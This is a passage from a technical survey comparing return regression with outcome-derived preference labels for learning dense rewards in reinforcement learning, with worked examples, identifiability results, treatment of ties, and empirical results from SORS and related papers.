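Steps 2 to 5 repeat until training ends. Any reinforcement-learning algorithm can carry out the last step. Memarian and colleagues used Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which learns from stored experience and rewards the agent for keeping some randomness in its actions.

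The agent needs no information beyond what ordinary reinforcement learning provides, and no one has to label pairs of trajectories by hand. A million steps of a task with 1,000-step episodes yield about 1,000 episodes and so about 500,000 pairs, although these pairs contain no more information than the 1,000 scores.

The alternation matters because a better policy visits states that were missing from the early data. Christiano and colleagues got poor results when they collected all comparisons at the start of training. On Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same rally endlessly.

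The reward network in SORS ends in four features, each between −1 and 1, and combines them using a weight vector with Euclidean norm 1, so every per-step reward is between −2 and 2. For stability, SORS trains four networks from different starting points and averages their outputs.

Memarian and colleagues considered using the learned function as a shaping potential, which would have guaranteed the same optimal policies as the original reward. They decided against it because potential shaping is equivalent to starting with different value estimates, and further training can erase the effect. Replacing the original reward with the learned function has a lasting effect but loses the general guarantee. Their theorem covers only deterministic dynamics and a learned reward that ranks every trajectory correctly.

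### From a label on an episode to a reward for a step

A label applies to a whole trajectory, so it may be unclear how the fit can tell a good step from a bad one. The answer lies in the updates. Suppose the learner keeps a separate reward for each state and action. After comparing a winner $\tau^+$ with a loser $\tau^-$, gradient descent changes each reward by

$$\Delta \hat r(s,a) = \eta\,\big(1-P(\tau^+\succ\tau^-)\big)\,\big(n_{\tau^+}(s,a)-n_{\tau^-}(s,a)\big),$$

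where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $n_\tau(s,a)$ counts the visits to that state and action in the trajectory. Every step of the winner gains and every step of the loser drops by the same amount, so steps that occur equally often in both keep their rewards. Comparing AC with BC in the running example raises A, lowers B and leaves C alone.

A single comparison of AD with BC is less helpful because it raises D along with A. The factor $1-P$ corrects this over time. It is the probability the model assigned to the losing trajectory, so pairs the model already predicts well have little further influence.

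The unbalanced data on which uniform credit failed earlier has nine episodes each of AD and BC and one each of AC and BD. Of the 118 pairs with different scores, 81 compare AD with BC, so the first updates push D above C. But the growing gap between A and B soon explains those 81 results. The 18 pairs that differ only in C and D then dominate the updates and push C back above D, a correction that averaging outcomes does not make.

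A neural network also generalises, because similar states share parameters. It can therefore give a step a high reward because the step resembles others that usually lead to good results. Christiano and colleagues suggest that this is why their robotics agents, trained with 1,400 computer-generated labels, did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward.

### The fit on the running example

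The four episodes AC, AD, BC and BD scored 4, 3, 1 and 0. Write $u = A - B$ and $v = C - D$ for the two differences that matter. The scores give six labels:

| Preferred | Other | Lead in learned return |
|---|---|---|
| AC | AD | $v$ |
| BC | BD | $v$ |
| AC | BC | $u$ |
| AD | BD | $u$ |
| AC | BD | $u+v$ |
| AD | BC | $u-v$ |

A reward function agrees with all six labels if and only if $u > v > 0$. The hidden values are $u = 3$ and $v = 1$, but 100 and 1, or 1.1 and 1, would produce the same labels. Regression recovered both differences exactly from the same episodes.

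The Bradley–Terry loss still prefers some of these solutions to others. With $\ell(x) = \log(1+e^{-x})$ as the cost of a pair with lead $x$, the total is

$$L(u,v) = 2\,\ell(u) + 2\,\ell(v) + \ell(u+v) + \ell(u-v).$$

The loss is 0.87 at the hidden rewards. Doubling every reward, to $u=6$ and $v=2$, lowers it to 0.28 because every lead doubles and every correct prediction becomes more confident. Scaling the rewards up further keeps lowering the loss, which approaches zero but has no minimum.

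This happens because the labels contain no noise. If a judge preferred AC to AD 73% of the time and AC to BC 95% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model would fit these frequencies with differences of 1 and 3, which are the true values. A program that compares exact scores labels AC as better every time in both cases, so its labels don't show that the second difference is three times the first.

Gradient descent makes the rewards grow without limit, and it also changes their ratio. Starting from the hidden values, the first update raises $v$ about 1.9 times as fast as $u$:

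$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial u} = 0.095 + 0.018 + 0.119 = 0.232,\qquad -\frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = 0.538 + 0.018 - 0.119 = 0.437 .$$

As the rewards grow, nearly all the remaining loss comes from the pairs with the smallest leads, $v$ and $u - v$. If $v$ is smaller, the updates mainly raise $v$. If $u - v$ is clearly smaller, they raise $u$ and lower $v$. The two leads therefore stay close together. They are equal when $u = 2v$, so the ratio of $u$ to $v$ drifts towards 2:1, whatever the hidden ratio was. The loss also favours 2:1 among rewards of a fixed size: $u = 2.83$ and $v = 1.41$ have the same sum of squares as 3 and 1, but a loss of 0.78 instead of 0.87.

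A penalty on large rewards stops the growth. Adding 0.3 times the sum of the four squared rewards gives a minimum at about $u = 1.94$ and $v = 1.01$. A weaker penalty allows larger rewards, but the ratio $u/v$ stays between about 1.9 and 2.

Limiting each reward to between −2 and 2, as the network in SORS does, gives $u = 4$ and $v = 2.4$, a ratio of 5:3. In every case the ranking fixes the order, but the ratio depends partly on the choice of penalty or limit. A limit on each step does little to limit the model's confidence when it compares long episodes, because the totals of two 1,000-step episodes can still differ by up to 4,000.

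Christiano and colleagues used several controls of this kind. They penalised large network weights, rescaled the rewards to a constant standard deviation, and assumed that 10% of the answers were random. That assumption caps the predicted probability at 95%. If the labels are perfect, larger rewards still reduce the loss, but the loss levels off at about 0.05 per pair.

All of these solutions rank the four trajectories correctly, so an agent trained on any of them will choose A and then C. The scale mainly affects training. In SAC, for example, larger rewards make the bonus for random actions count for less, so the agent explores less.

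Using only the order also limits the damage from an outlier, but doesn't eliminate it. If a logging error changes the score of BD from 0 to 10, BD wins all three of its comparisons. The best fit is then $u = 0$ and $v = -1.1$, which wrongly puts D above C and makes BD and AD look equally good. An error of a million points would give the same result, whereas the least-squares rewards would grow with the error.

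### Results on control tasks

Memarian and colleagues tested SORS on six simulated movement tasks from MuJoCo: Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Swimmer, Ant and Humanoid. Instead of a reward at every step, the agent received the sum of its usual rewards every 20 steps. A 1,000-step episode therefore still contained 50 rewards, which makes these tasks easier than tasks that give a single reward at the end of the episode. They trained SORS for a million steps with five random seeds per task and compared it with SAC trained on the delayed reward and on the original per-step reward.

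SORS learned faster than SAC with the delayed reward on all six tasks. It also matched SAC with the original reward on every task except HalfCheetah, and reached a better final policy on Swimmer. A learned dense reward therefore helped, but the experiments include no method that regresses on returns, so we can't tell whether least squares on the same episodes would have helped as much.

*Autonomous Reward Shaping via Self-Generated Trajectories for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Minoshima and Arai, 2026) makes one such comparison. Its agent also ranks its own trajectories, but adds the learned reward to the environment's reward instead of replacing it. The baselines on MuJoCo tasks include RRD, the regression method that fits random subsets of steps, as well as PPO, two methods that reward novelty, and one that imitates the agent's own best episodes.

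With a 20-step delay, the ranking method learned faster than these baselines and matched or exceeded their final performance on most tasks. When reward came only at the end of the episode, the ranking method reliably reached high returns, while the baselines tended to settle at low ones.

This is the most direct evidence that ranking can beat regression on delayed rewards. It seems inconsistent with the results of Ren and colleagues, whose agents learned well with RRD when the only reward came at the end. Differences in the learning algorithm or the amount of training might explain the discrepancy. One comparison with one regression method isn't enough to tell whether the ranking itself caused the better result.

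Christiano and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They replaced the comparisons with the true total reward of each clip, which the network learned to predict by least squares, and kept the rest of their system the same. On the robotics tasks, with 700 computer-generated labels and five runs, comparisons worked much better. They think this is because the scale of the rewards varied widely, which made the totals hard to fit. On Atari, where they had reduced rewards to little more than their sign, the two kinds of label gave clearly different results from game to game, but neither was consistently better. However, the clips lasted only a second or two, and the program that labelled them had access to the reward on every step.

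In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) also derived ratings and comparisons from the same returns. They converted the return of each segment of up to 50 steps into a rating from 1 to 10 and fitted the ratings by least squares. For the comparisons, they left out pairs with nearly equal returns and used the Bradley–Terry loss. They trained agents in ten environments, including six MuJoCo tasks, with 10,000 segments per dataset. Ratings, comparisons and four other kinds of feedback gave broadly competitive results, and the best kind varied with the task.

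A scale from 1 to 10 removes extreme values, so this result fits Christiano and colleagues' explanation. Much of the advantage of comparisons may come from avoiding a badly scaled target, in which case a better scale would give regression much of the same benefit.

Longer tasks are harder for preference-based rewards. *VADAR* (Saxena, Goel and colleagues, 2026) used such rewards as a baseline in simulated robot tasks such as loading a dishwasher. The paper's own method divides a task into subgoals and trains a network to predict the agent's future success at each one. The preference baseline learned a reward for each state by comparing whole successful episodes with whole failed ones. *VADAR* gave this baseline about 500 varied trajectories to start with, updated it every 5,000 steps and recomputed the rewards of stored experience after each update.

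Plain success or failure was the most reliable label tried. The finer labels tried first were discounted returns, which were noisy because they depended on the policy that produced the trajectory, and estimates from an expert's value function, which were poor in states the expert rarely visited.

VADAR matched or beat every baseline when it used the strongest of its three learning algorithms. It was the only method to converge on the dishwasher task, and its success rate was nearly double that of the best alternative when the robot had to put a pan and a sponge in a sink. The preference baseline lacked the subgoal information, so Saxena and colleagues also tested a version with a separate preference-based reward for each subgoal. This version did worse than VADAR on all four tasks they tried, and on two of them it did no better than the imitation policy it started from. They suspect that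 small errors in the learned reward add up over a long task. They did not test regression on returns, so the errors may come from learning a reward at all, rather than from learning it from rankings.

*Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies* (2026) creates preference labels by comparing how far the robot has progressed with its task in each segment. When the true reward was dense, these labels worked about as well as labels based on that reward. On two robot tasks with sparse rewards, they worked better because the sparse reward gave nearly the same value to segments that differed in progress.

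### Before the first success

Episodes can be ranked only if their outcomes differ. Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla (2022), in *Exploration-Guided Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Rewards*, object that SORS can learn nothing useful until the agent has found some reward. If a robot is rewarded only for escaping a maze and has never escaped, all its episodes score zero and the labels contain no information.

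They analyse a row of states in which the agent starts in the middle and earns a reward only at the right-hand end. For a simplified learner, the expected number of steps needed to learn the best policy depends on $n_1$, the number of states to the right of the start, and $n_2$, the number to the left:

| Learned reward | Bonus for rarely visited states | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | At least $2^{n_1-1}$ |
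| Yes | No | At least $2^{n_1-1}$ |
| No | Yes | $n_1(n_1+n_2+2)$ |
| Yes | Yes | At most $n_1+n_2+2$ |

For 20 states on the right and 40 on the left, these numbers are about 524,000 without the bonus, 1,240 with the bonus alone and 62 with both. The learned reward in this analysis comes from the researchers' method rather than from a ranking, but the obstacle is the same.

Regression has the same problem, since least squares fits a reward of zero everywhere if every return is zero. The objection therefore concerns exploration more than the choice between scores and rankings. It also matters much less when scores are graded. A robot that moves at random will travel farther in some episodes than in others, so SORS had usable labels from the start. In win-or-lose tasks, an exploration bonus or a few successful demonstrations can produce the first difference in returns.

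Devidze and colleagues raise another point that does count against rankings. Suppose one state gives a reward of 0.01 and a distant goal gives 1. Until the agent finds the goal, an episode with a return of 0.01 is preferred to an episode with a return of 0, and the label is the same as it would be for a real success. The learned reward may then draw the agent strongly towards the state with the small reward, whereas regression would give that state a reward of about 0.01.

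To test this, the researchers built a task in which the agent must pick up the correct key out of ten before going to a goal, and earns only 0.01 for arriving with a wrong key. A variant of SORS that also kept the environment's reward did worse over 30 runs than learning with no added reward. Two methods that do not use rankings also did worse, so the loss of scale can't be the whole explanation.

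### Accurate rankings from a wrong reward

A learned reward can predict preferences almost perfectly and still train a bad agent. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, demonstrated this on three simulated robot tasks. They trained each reward on 52,326 pairs of trajectories, labelled using the true reward, and checked it on pairs that it had not seen. They then trained one agent on the learned reward and another on the true reward:

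| Task | Correct predictions on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards gave the failing agents higher totals than the successful ones, so the learning algorithm did not cause the failures. In the reaching task, the failing agent earned about 45 points under the learned reward, and the successful agent earned about 3.

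In the feeding task, nearly all the training trajectories approached the person's mouth from the front, so the data didn't distinguish bringing the spoon closer to the mouth from moving it farther in one direction. The network rewarded movement in that direction, and the agent learned to move the spoon past the mouth and behind the head. In the reaching task, the network's inputs included the arm's joint angles and speeds, which are not part of the true reward, and the agent learned to fold its arm and spin. Removing these inputs greatly improved performance.

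Tien and colleagues call this causal confusion, meaning that the learned reward relies on features that accompany good outcomes in the data but do not cause them. Testing on similar pairs can't reveal the mistake, because the same features accompany good outcomes there too. The agent then maximises the learned reward, which takes it to states where those features no longer accompany good outcomes. Least squares could lead to the same mistake, since it would use the same inputs and trajectories, but these experiments did not include it.

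SORS has some protection because it keeps collecting data. If its agent began to spin, the environment would give those episodes low scores, the new labels would contradict the learned reward, and the next update could correct it. Tien and colleagues recommend repeated feedback for this reason, and it takes much less work when the environment scores each new episode than when a person must judge it. The correction still depends on the agent occasionally doing better. If every new episode fails in the same way and gets the same score, the new comparisons contain no example of what the agent should have done.

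## What returns and rankings each reveal about the reward

More varied trajectories might have corrected the misleading rewards that Tien and colleagues found. But some uncertainty about the reward remains no matter how many trajectories the learner is trained on, because different reward functions can produce the same returns or the same ranking. How much uncertainty remains depends on whether the labels are returns or rankings.

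### Partial identifiability

A reward function is partially identifiable from a kind of data if several reward functions fit even an unlimited amount of it. Skalse and colleagues treat a data source as a function $f$ that turns a reward function $R$ into data $f(R)$, which is the return of every trajectory for return regression and the ranking of all trajectories for outcome-derived preferences. Two reward functions belong to the same group if $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$. With unlimited data, the learner can find the group that contains the true reward function but can't tell which member it is.

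The choice may not matter. Let $g(R)$ stand for whatever the learner wants to compute from the reward, such as the set of optimal policies, and let $R^*$ be the true reward. The data are sufficient if, for every candidate $R'$,

$$f(R') = f(R^*) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R') = g(R^*).$$

Regression on the running example passes this test, since all the rewards that fit the four returns lead to the same optimal policy.

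Preference labels computed from returns can't narrow down the reward any further than the returns do. If two reward functions give every trajectory the same return, they also rank the trajectories the same way, so the set of reward functions consistent with the rankings is at least as large as the set consistent with the returns.

Skalse and colleagues describe each group by the changes to a reward that keep it in the group. They assume finitely many states and actions and a known discount factor. In all the results for whole episodes, a transition that no episode can reach may have any reward.

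### Four kinds of label on the running example

If the learner knows the exact return of every trajectory, it can determine the reward up to potential shaping with a potential of zero at the start. In the running example, the remaining ambiguity is the shift between the two stages that regression could not determine. The size of that shift is the potential of the point between the stages.

More reward functions give the same returns if the reward for the second step can depend on the first, because the states after A and after B can then have different potentials. Setting these potentials to −3 and 0 moves A's 3 points to the next step, so the reward is 0 for A, 4 for C after A, and 3 for D after A. All the reward now comes at the last step, as in the original episodic task, and the returns are unchanged.

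Exact returns therefore don't favour a dense reward over a delayed one. A regression method that learns a dense reward does so because of some other constraint, such as requiring each place to have one fixed reward. Arjona-Medina and colleagues define a reward redistribution as any procedure that preserves each sequence's return, or the expected return given that sequence. RUDDER uses one that leaves no expected reward for later steps.

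Suppose a judge compares every pair of trajectories many times and errs according to the Bradley–Terry model. The frequencies with which the judge prefers each trajectory determine all differences between returns but not their level. In the running example, they give A − B = 3 and C − D = 1, while A and B can shift together by one amount and C and D by another. In general, the reward is known up to potential shaping with the same potential $k$ in every starting state. If the potential were 0 in one starting state and 5 in another, episodes from the second would lose 5 points relative to those from the first, and some comparisons between them would change. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, prove that shaping is guaranteed to preserve the order of two distributions of trajectories if and only if they share a distribution of starting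 states.

A third kind of label compares lotteries, in which chance decides which trajectory occurs. The judge prefers the lottery with the higher expected return. A lottery with a 3/4 chance of AC and a 1/4 chance of BD has an expected return of 3, the same as AD for certain. The judge is therefore indifferent between them, which reveals that A − B is three times C − D. Enough such comparisons determine the reward up to multiplication by a positive constant and shaping, again with equal potentials in all starting states.

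Muslimani and colleagues give an example in which a safe drive is worth 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. Under this reward, a 90% chance of a safe drive and a 10% chance of a crash is worth 4, more than staying parked. A person who would rather stay parked must rate the crash below −90, if the other two values stay the same. The three certain outcomes rank in the same order either way, so only the comparison between the gamble and staying parked reveals the disagreement.

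Outcome-derived preferences are noiseless comparisons of single trajectories. Skalse and colleagues prove that such a ranking leaves the reward at least as ambiguous as the lottery comparisons do. They do not describe this ambiguity exactly, but they note that in some tasks the reward can change in further ways without altering the ranking. In the running example, which is one of these tasks, the ranking requires only $u > v > 0$, where $u = A - B$ and $v = C - D$. The ratio of $u$ to $v$ can therefore change, whereas shaping and rescaling would preserve it.

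| Label | What it determines in the running example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Exact returns | $u=3$, $v=1$, and the level of the returns | A shift between the two stages |
| Bradley–Terry frequencies | $u=3$, $v=1$ | A separate shift for each stage |
| Lottery comparisons | $u=3v>0$ | Both shifts and the scale |
| Noiseless comparisons | $u>v>0$ | Both shifts, the scale and the ratio |

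All of this concerns whole episodes. If a judge who follows the Bradley–Terry model could also compare fragments of any length, the frequencies of the judge's choices would determine the reward of every possible transition exactly. A fragment with no steps has a return of zero, so how often the judge prefers a single step to it determines that step's reward.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) point out in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that clips of equal length are less informative because adding a constant to every reward changes both clips' totals by the same amount. In a maze with a reward of −1 per step, the agent should hurry to the exit. With +1 per step it should never leave, but undiscounted clips of equal length would get the same labels in both cases. Comparing whole episodes of different lengths would distinguish the two rewards.

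Knox and colleagues also prove that, without noise, preferences between fixed-length clips can fail to identify the best route even when the dynamics are deterministic. Suppose an agent can finish at once with a reward of −10 or take two steps with equal negative rewards. Taking the two steps is better if each gives −1 and worse if each gives −6. One-step clips produce the same labels in both cases, because −1 and −6 both rank above −10. Labels on whole episodes distinguish the cases, because the two-step return is −2 in the first, which ranks above −10, and −12 in the second, which ranks below it.

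### Why noise can reveal the size of a gap

It may seem odd that a judge who makes mistakes provides more information than a perfect one. The explanation is that Bradley–Terry errors become rarer as the gap grows. Solving the model for the gap gives

$$G(\tau_1) - G(\tau_2) = \log\frac{P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2)}{1 - P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2)} .$$

For a perfect judge the frequency is 100% whatever the lead, and the formula gives an infinite gap.

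Skalse and colleagues stress that the result depends on the exact form of the errors. If a judge picks the wrong trajectory 10% of the time regardless of the gap, the better trajectory wins 90% of the time in every pair, and the sizes of the gaps can't be recovered. Recovering them also requires knowing the judge's overall accuracy, because a careful judge with small rewards and a careless one with large rewards can produce the same frequencies. Without knowing that accuracy, we can recover only the ratios between gaps.

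Real datasets rarely contain such frequencies. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, object that preference data for language models usually contain only one comparison of each pair of responses, which can't show how often one would win. They add that people would almost unanimously prefer an answer without an obvious spelling error to the same answer with it, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice. The Bradley–Terry model would treat the two improvements as equally large. Even when the model holds, large gaps are hard to measure, because a trajectory that leads by 10 in return loses only about once in 22,000 comparisons.

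The objection about single comparisons is weaker when many pairs share the same steps. In the running example, the gap between AC and AD is the same as the gap between BC and BD, so an additive model can pool the results of both comparisons.

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm trained only on choices between answers can always find the best language model. One model might correct a serious medical error while another improves the style of two other answers, and the choices alone don't show which matters more. So they asked five people how much they would pay for an improvement, and collected more than 25,000 answers. On new data, a model trained on these amounts predicted them with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices alone. An episode's return provides this kind of number without extra work.

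If a trajectory always gets the same score, labels derived from scores always rank a given pair the same way, so their frequencies don't reveal the size of the gap. If the scores are noisy, the label for the same pair can vary between episodes, and a larger gap makes a reversal less likely. Independent Gumbel noise, for example, would produce exactly Bradley–Terry frequencies. But if the scale of the scores is reliable, the learner can estimate the gap more directly by averaging each trajectory's scores.

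A program could also create lottery comparisons by comparing the average scores of groups of episodes. The labels would then depend on the sizes of the scores again, so they would no longer be independent of the scale.

### Rescaling the scores

This independence is the main advantage of a ranking. If $h$ is strictly increasing, then $h(Y_1) > h(Y_2)$ exactly when $Y_1 > Y_2$, so replacing every outcome $Y$ with $h(Y)$ changes no labels. Squaring the running example's scores to 16, 9, 1 and 0 therefore doesn't change any of the six labels or the condition $u > v > 0$.

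Regression cannot fit the squared scores exactly. With one episode of each kind, it gives $u = 12$ and $v = 4$. This happens to keep the original 3:1 ratio, but cubing the scores gives 45 and 19, which does not. Predictions for new trajectories also get worse. Using the original scores for AC, AD and BC, regression correctly predicted 0 for BD, but using the squared scores it predicts 9 + 1 − 16 = −6.

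Rescaling can also change the order of predictions. If the learner has seen AC, BC and BD but never AD, regression on the original scores predicts 4 − 1 + 0 = 3 for AD and correctly puts it above BC. If a different scale turns 4, 1 and 0 into 1.1, 1 and 0, the prediction for AD becomes 0.1, and regression wrongly puts it below BC. The ranking of the three observed episodes requires only that $u$ and $v$ be positive, so it leaves the order of AD and BC open on any scale.

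Ranking doesn't depend on the outcome's scale, so it also requires a weaker form of additivity than regression does. Some increasing function of the outcome must be a sum of per-step rewards, but the outcome itself need not be. For example, if the outcome is a product of positive per-step factors, its logarithm is a sum. Taking the logarithm doesn't change the ranking, but regression works only on the logarithm.

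Even the weaker condition fails in the keys-and-doors example, where only key A with door C and key B with door D succeed. Ranking AC above AD requires C to have a higher reward than D, but ranking BD above BC requires the opposite. Ren and colleagues also describe preference-based reward learning as having the same sum structure as return regression.

In *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, Yu (2026) tested whether fitting per-step rewards to comparisons helps. Yu's method compares what happens from a given step onward in several trajectories and uses the results directly to update the policy. Across six environments, learning a reward from the same comparisons worked no better than this method, and it worked worse when per-step rewards explained the comparisons poorly. Using comparisons instead of numerical returns did not detectably reduce performance, although the method still fell short of PPO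 with ordinary rewards on HalfCheetah.

Yu also points out that the invariance applies only to transformations of the outcome being compared, since transforming each step's reward can change the order of the sums. For example, rewards of 2 and 2 have a larger sum than rewards of 3 and 0, but squaring each reward reverses the order, with sums of 8 and 9.

### Ties and win-or-lose outcomes

A strict preference gives an inequality between two returns, whereas a tie gives an equation. Skalse and colleagues show how much this can matter with a task that has two actions, one earning 1 and the other $1+\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Taking the first action twice is worth as much as taking the second once, and this tie fixes the ratio of their rewards. Apart from the rewards of impossible transitions, only the overall scale remains unknown, even though the comparisons contain no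 noise.

Memarian and colleagues include ties in their definition of order equivalence. Two reward functions with returns $G_1$ and $G_2$ are order equivalent if, for all trajectories $\tau_i$ and $\tau_j$,

$$G_1(\tau_i) \le G_1(\tau_j) \iff G_2(\tau_i) \le G_2(\tau_j).$$

Two trajectories with equal returns under one reward satisfy the inequality in both directions, so they must also have equal returns under the other.

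This has a strong consequence when the outcome is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. All wins must have the same learned return, $g_1$, and all losses must have the same lower return, $g_0$. The learned return of any trajectory is then

$$\hat G(\tau) = g_0 + (g_1 - g_0)\,Y(\tau),$$

which is the outcome up to scale and shift. Return regression looks for $\hat G(\tau) = Y(\tau)$. A ranking with all its ties therefore has the same solutions as regression, apart from two constants, and the learned return is as good as the outcome even for averages over chance.

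Suppose the learner in the running example sees a win when the score is at least 3. AC and AD then win, and BC and BD lose. The ties require C = D, and the wins require A > B. Regression gives A − B = 1 and C − D = 0, which is the same solution with the scale fixed.

This conclusion fails if the learner discards ties. The four remaining comparisons require only that A − B be larger than |C − D|. Rewards of 2 for A, 1 for C and 0 for B and D satisfy them, but produce four different returns (3, 2, 1 and 0) instead of two. Rewarding D instead of C would also satisfy the comparisons, although neither choice affects the outcome.

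Testing such a reward only on pairs of wins and losses would not reveal the difference. Muslimani and colleagues measure agreement between two rankings with Kendall's tau-b, which takes ties into account. If $P$ pairs agree, $Q$ pairs disagree, and $X$ and $Y$ pairs tie in only the first or only the second ranking, the measure is

$$\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X)(P+Q+Y)}} .$$

With the rewards above, four pairs agree, none disagree and two tie only in the outcome. The result is $4/\sqrt{4\cdot 6}$, or about 0.82. A perfect match would give 1.

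Keeping the ties can make the problem unsolvable. If only AC wins, the tie between AD and BD requires A = B, and the tie between BC and BD requires C = D. AC would then tie with BD as well, so no fixed reward for each place is order equivalent to this outcome. A dense reward can still respect every tie if it may depend on the previous place. The agent earns 0.5 for A, then gains another 0.5 at C or loses the first 0.5 at D, and it gets no reward on any path through B.

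Without the ties, a simple reward of 1 for A and 1 for C satisfies all three comparisons. An agent that chooses A and then D loses but still gets partial credit for a good start. This may speed up learning, but the outcomes don't guarantee that partial credit goes to useful steps. In the previous case, for example, the reward for C or D was arbitrary.

The treatment of ties matters because wins and losses produce so many of them. If a fraction $p$ of episodes succeed, two random episodes tie with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. This is at least 50%, and it is 82% when one episode in ten succeeds. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) lists three standard treatments: count a tie as a win for both sides, count it as half a win for each, or leave it out. For a tied pair with a gap of $x$ in learned return, half a win each gives a loss of

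$$\tfrac12\log(1+e^{-x}) + \tfrac12\log(1+e^{x}),$$

which is lowest at $x = 0$. It rises from 0.69 there to 0.81 at a gap of 1 and 2.02 at a gap of 4, so training pulls the two returns together. Counting a full win for each side doubles the pull. Knox and colleagues and Yu both use half a win.

The published loss for SORS labels the second trajectory in a tied pair as the winner. SORS draws its pairs at random, so each trajectory in a tied pair should come second about half the time, which on average has the same effect as giving each one half a win. Saxena and colleagues' preference baseline compared only successes with failures, so it had no ties.

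Other models give ties a probability of their own. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes the Rao–Kupper model, in which a lead must exceed a threshold to count as a win:

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{1}{1+\nu\,e^{-(\hat G(\tau_1)-\hat G(\tau_2))}}, \qquad \nu \ge 1.$$

At $\nu = 3$, two trajectories with equal returns tie half the time. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) applies this idea to preference training and also finds that such models make ties likely when the gap is small. But even with noiseless labels, the model can fit a tie between unequal returns if the gap is below the threshold, so it does not enforce order equivalence.

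Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, distinguish indifference, where two trajectories are equally good, from incomparability, where each is better in a different respect. A fast but risky drive and a slow but safe one may be incomparable. They note that practical methods discard incomparable pairs, regardless of why they are incomparable. An episodic outcome is a single number, so two equal scores mean indifference, and discarding the pair loses a valid equation between their returns.

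Discarding ties is less harmful if winning is partly random even for a fixed trajectory. Suppose each trajectory wins with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-G})$, as in the yes-or-no feedback that Liu and colleagues studied. Among pairs with one win and one loss, the odds that the first trajectory is the winner are

$$\frac{p_1(1-p_2)}{p_2(1-p_1)} = e^{G(\tau_1)-G(\tau_2)} .$$

These are exactly the Bradley–Terry odds. The remaining labels still reveal the differences between returns, and only their common level is lost.

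### The premises compared

Errors in the labels affect the methods differently. Regression remains correct on average if the errors in each trajectory's score average to zero. Ranking works only if the better trajectory wins more than half of its comparisons, and it works best when the mistakes are between nearly equal trajectories. In Yu's experiments with direct policy updates, flipping 25% of labels independently made learning collapse, while the same rate of errors concentrated near ties barely affected it. Small errors in a score do less harm to ranking because they reverse only close comparisons.

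Both methods require knowing which states and actions produced the outcome. A robot with imperfect sensors has only a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) analyses how a wrong model of the dynamics distorts these beliefs. The errors carry over into the features that describe each trajectory, and then into the learned reward. Least-squares regression on returns would have the same problem if it used the same features.

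The identifiability results also assume that the learner has data on every possible trajectory. In practice, the data constrain the rewards of unvisited states no more than those of unreachable ones. Muslimani and colleagues warn that trajectories from a small part of a task can hide errors elsewhere, and recommend collecting clearly different kinds of behaviour. In their small grid task, agreement scores from 12 varied trajectories correlated closely with scores from 1,200, but a task with more states may need many more than 12.

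| Premise | Return regression | Outcome-derived preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Additivity | The outcome is a sum of per-step rewards. | Some increasing function of the outcome is a sum of per-step rewards. |
| Score magnitudes | Equal differences in score matter equally. | Only the order of the scores matters. |
| Label noise | Errors in a trajectory's score average to zero. | The better trajectory wins most of its comparisons. Frequencies reveal the gaps only if the error model is right. |
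| Ties | Equal scores call for equal returns. | Ties call for equal returns if they count as half a win each, and impose nothing if the learner drops them. |
| State information | The recorded states and actions contain everything the reward depends on. | The same. |
| Coverage | The episodes combine steps in enough ways to solve for the reward differences that matter. | The comparisons must also show which of these differences are larger. |

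## How many trajectories each kind of label needs

With unlimited data, the kind of label is the only limit on what a learner can find out about the reward. The number of trajectories and how they were chosen also matter when data is limited. In offline learning, the learner has only $n$ trajectories, which a behaviour policy $\mu$ has already generated. In online learning, the agent runs its own policies and adds the results to its data, as in the regret bounds of Efroni and colleagues.

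Offline guarantees depend on how well the recorded trajectories cover what a good policy would do. Write $d^\pi_t(s,a)$ for the probability that policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$. The coverage coefficient, also called state-action concentrability, is the largest ratio between this probability and the same probability under the behaviour policy:

$$C(\pi) = \max_{t,s,a}\ \frac{d^\pi_t(s,a)}{d^\mu_t(s,a)} .$$

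Suppose the behaviour policy in the running example goes to A in 10% of episodes and, independently, to C in 50%. The best policy always goes to A and then C, so the ratios are 10 and 2, and the coefficient is 10.

One could instead compare the probabilities of whole trajectories. AC makes up 5% of the recorded episodes, which gives a ratio of 20. The gap between the two measures grows quickly as episodes get longer. If the behaviour policy picks one of two actions at random at each of 20 steps, each action appears at any given step in half of the episodes, so the coverage coefficient is at most 2. But any particular trajectory appears only about once in a million episodes.

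### Why covering the steps is enough

Return regression fits the totals of whole trajectories, so it might seem to need good coverage of whole trajectories. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that coverage of individual steps is enough. Their procedure splits the recorded episodes in half, fits per-step rewards to one half by least squares, and uses them to fill in the missing rewards in the other half. Any offline method designed for per-step rewards can then take over. If returns lie between 0 and 1, the error in the estimated value of a policy $\pi$ is at most of order

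$$T^{3/2}\sqrt{C(\pi)/n},$$

apart from a logarithmic factor for the number of candidate reward functions.

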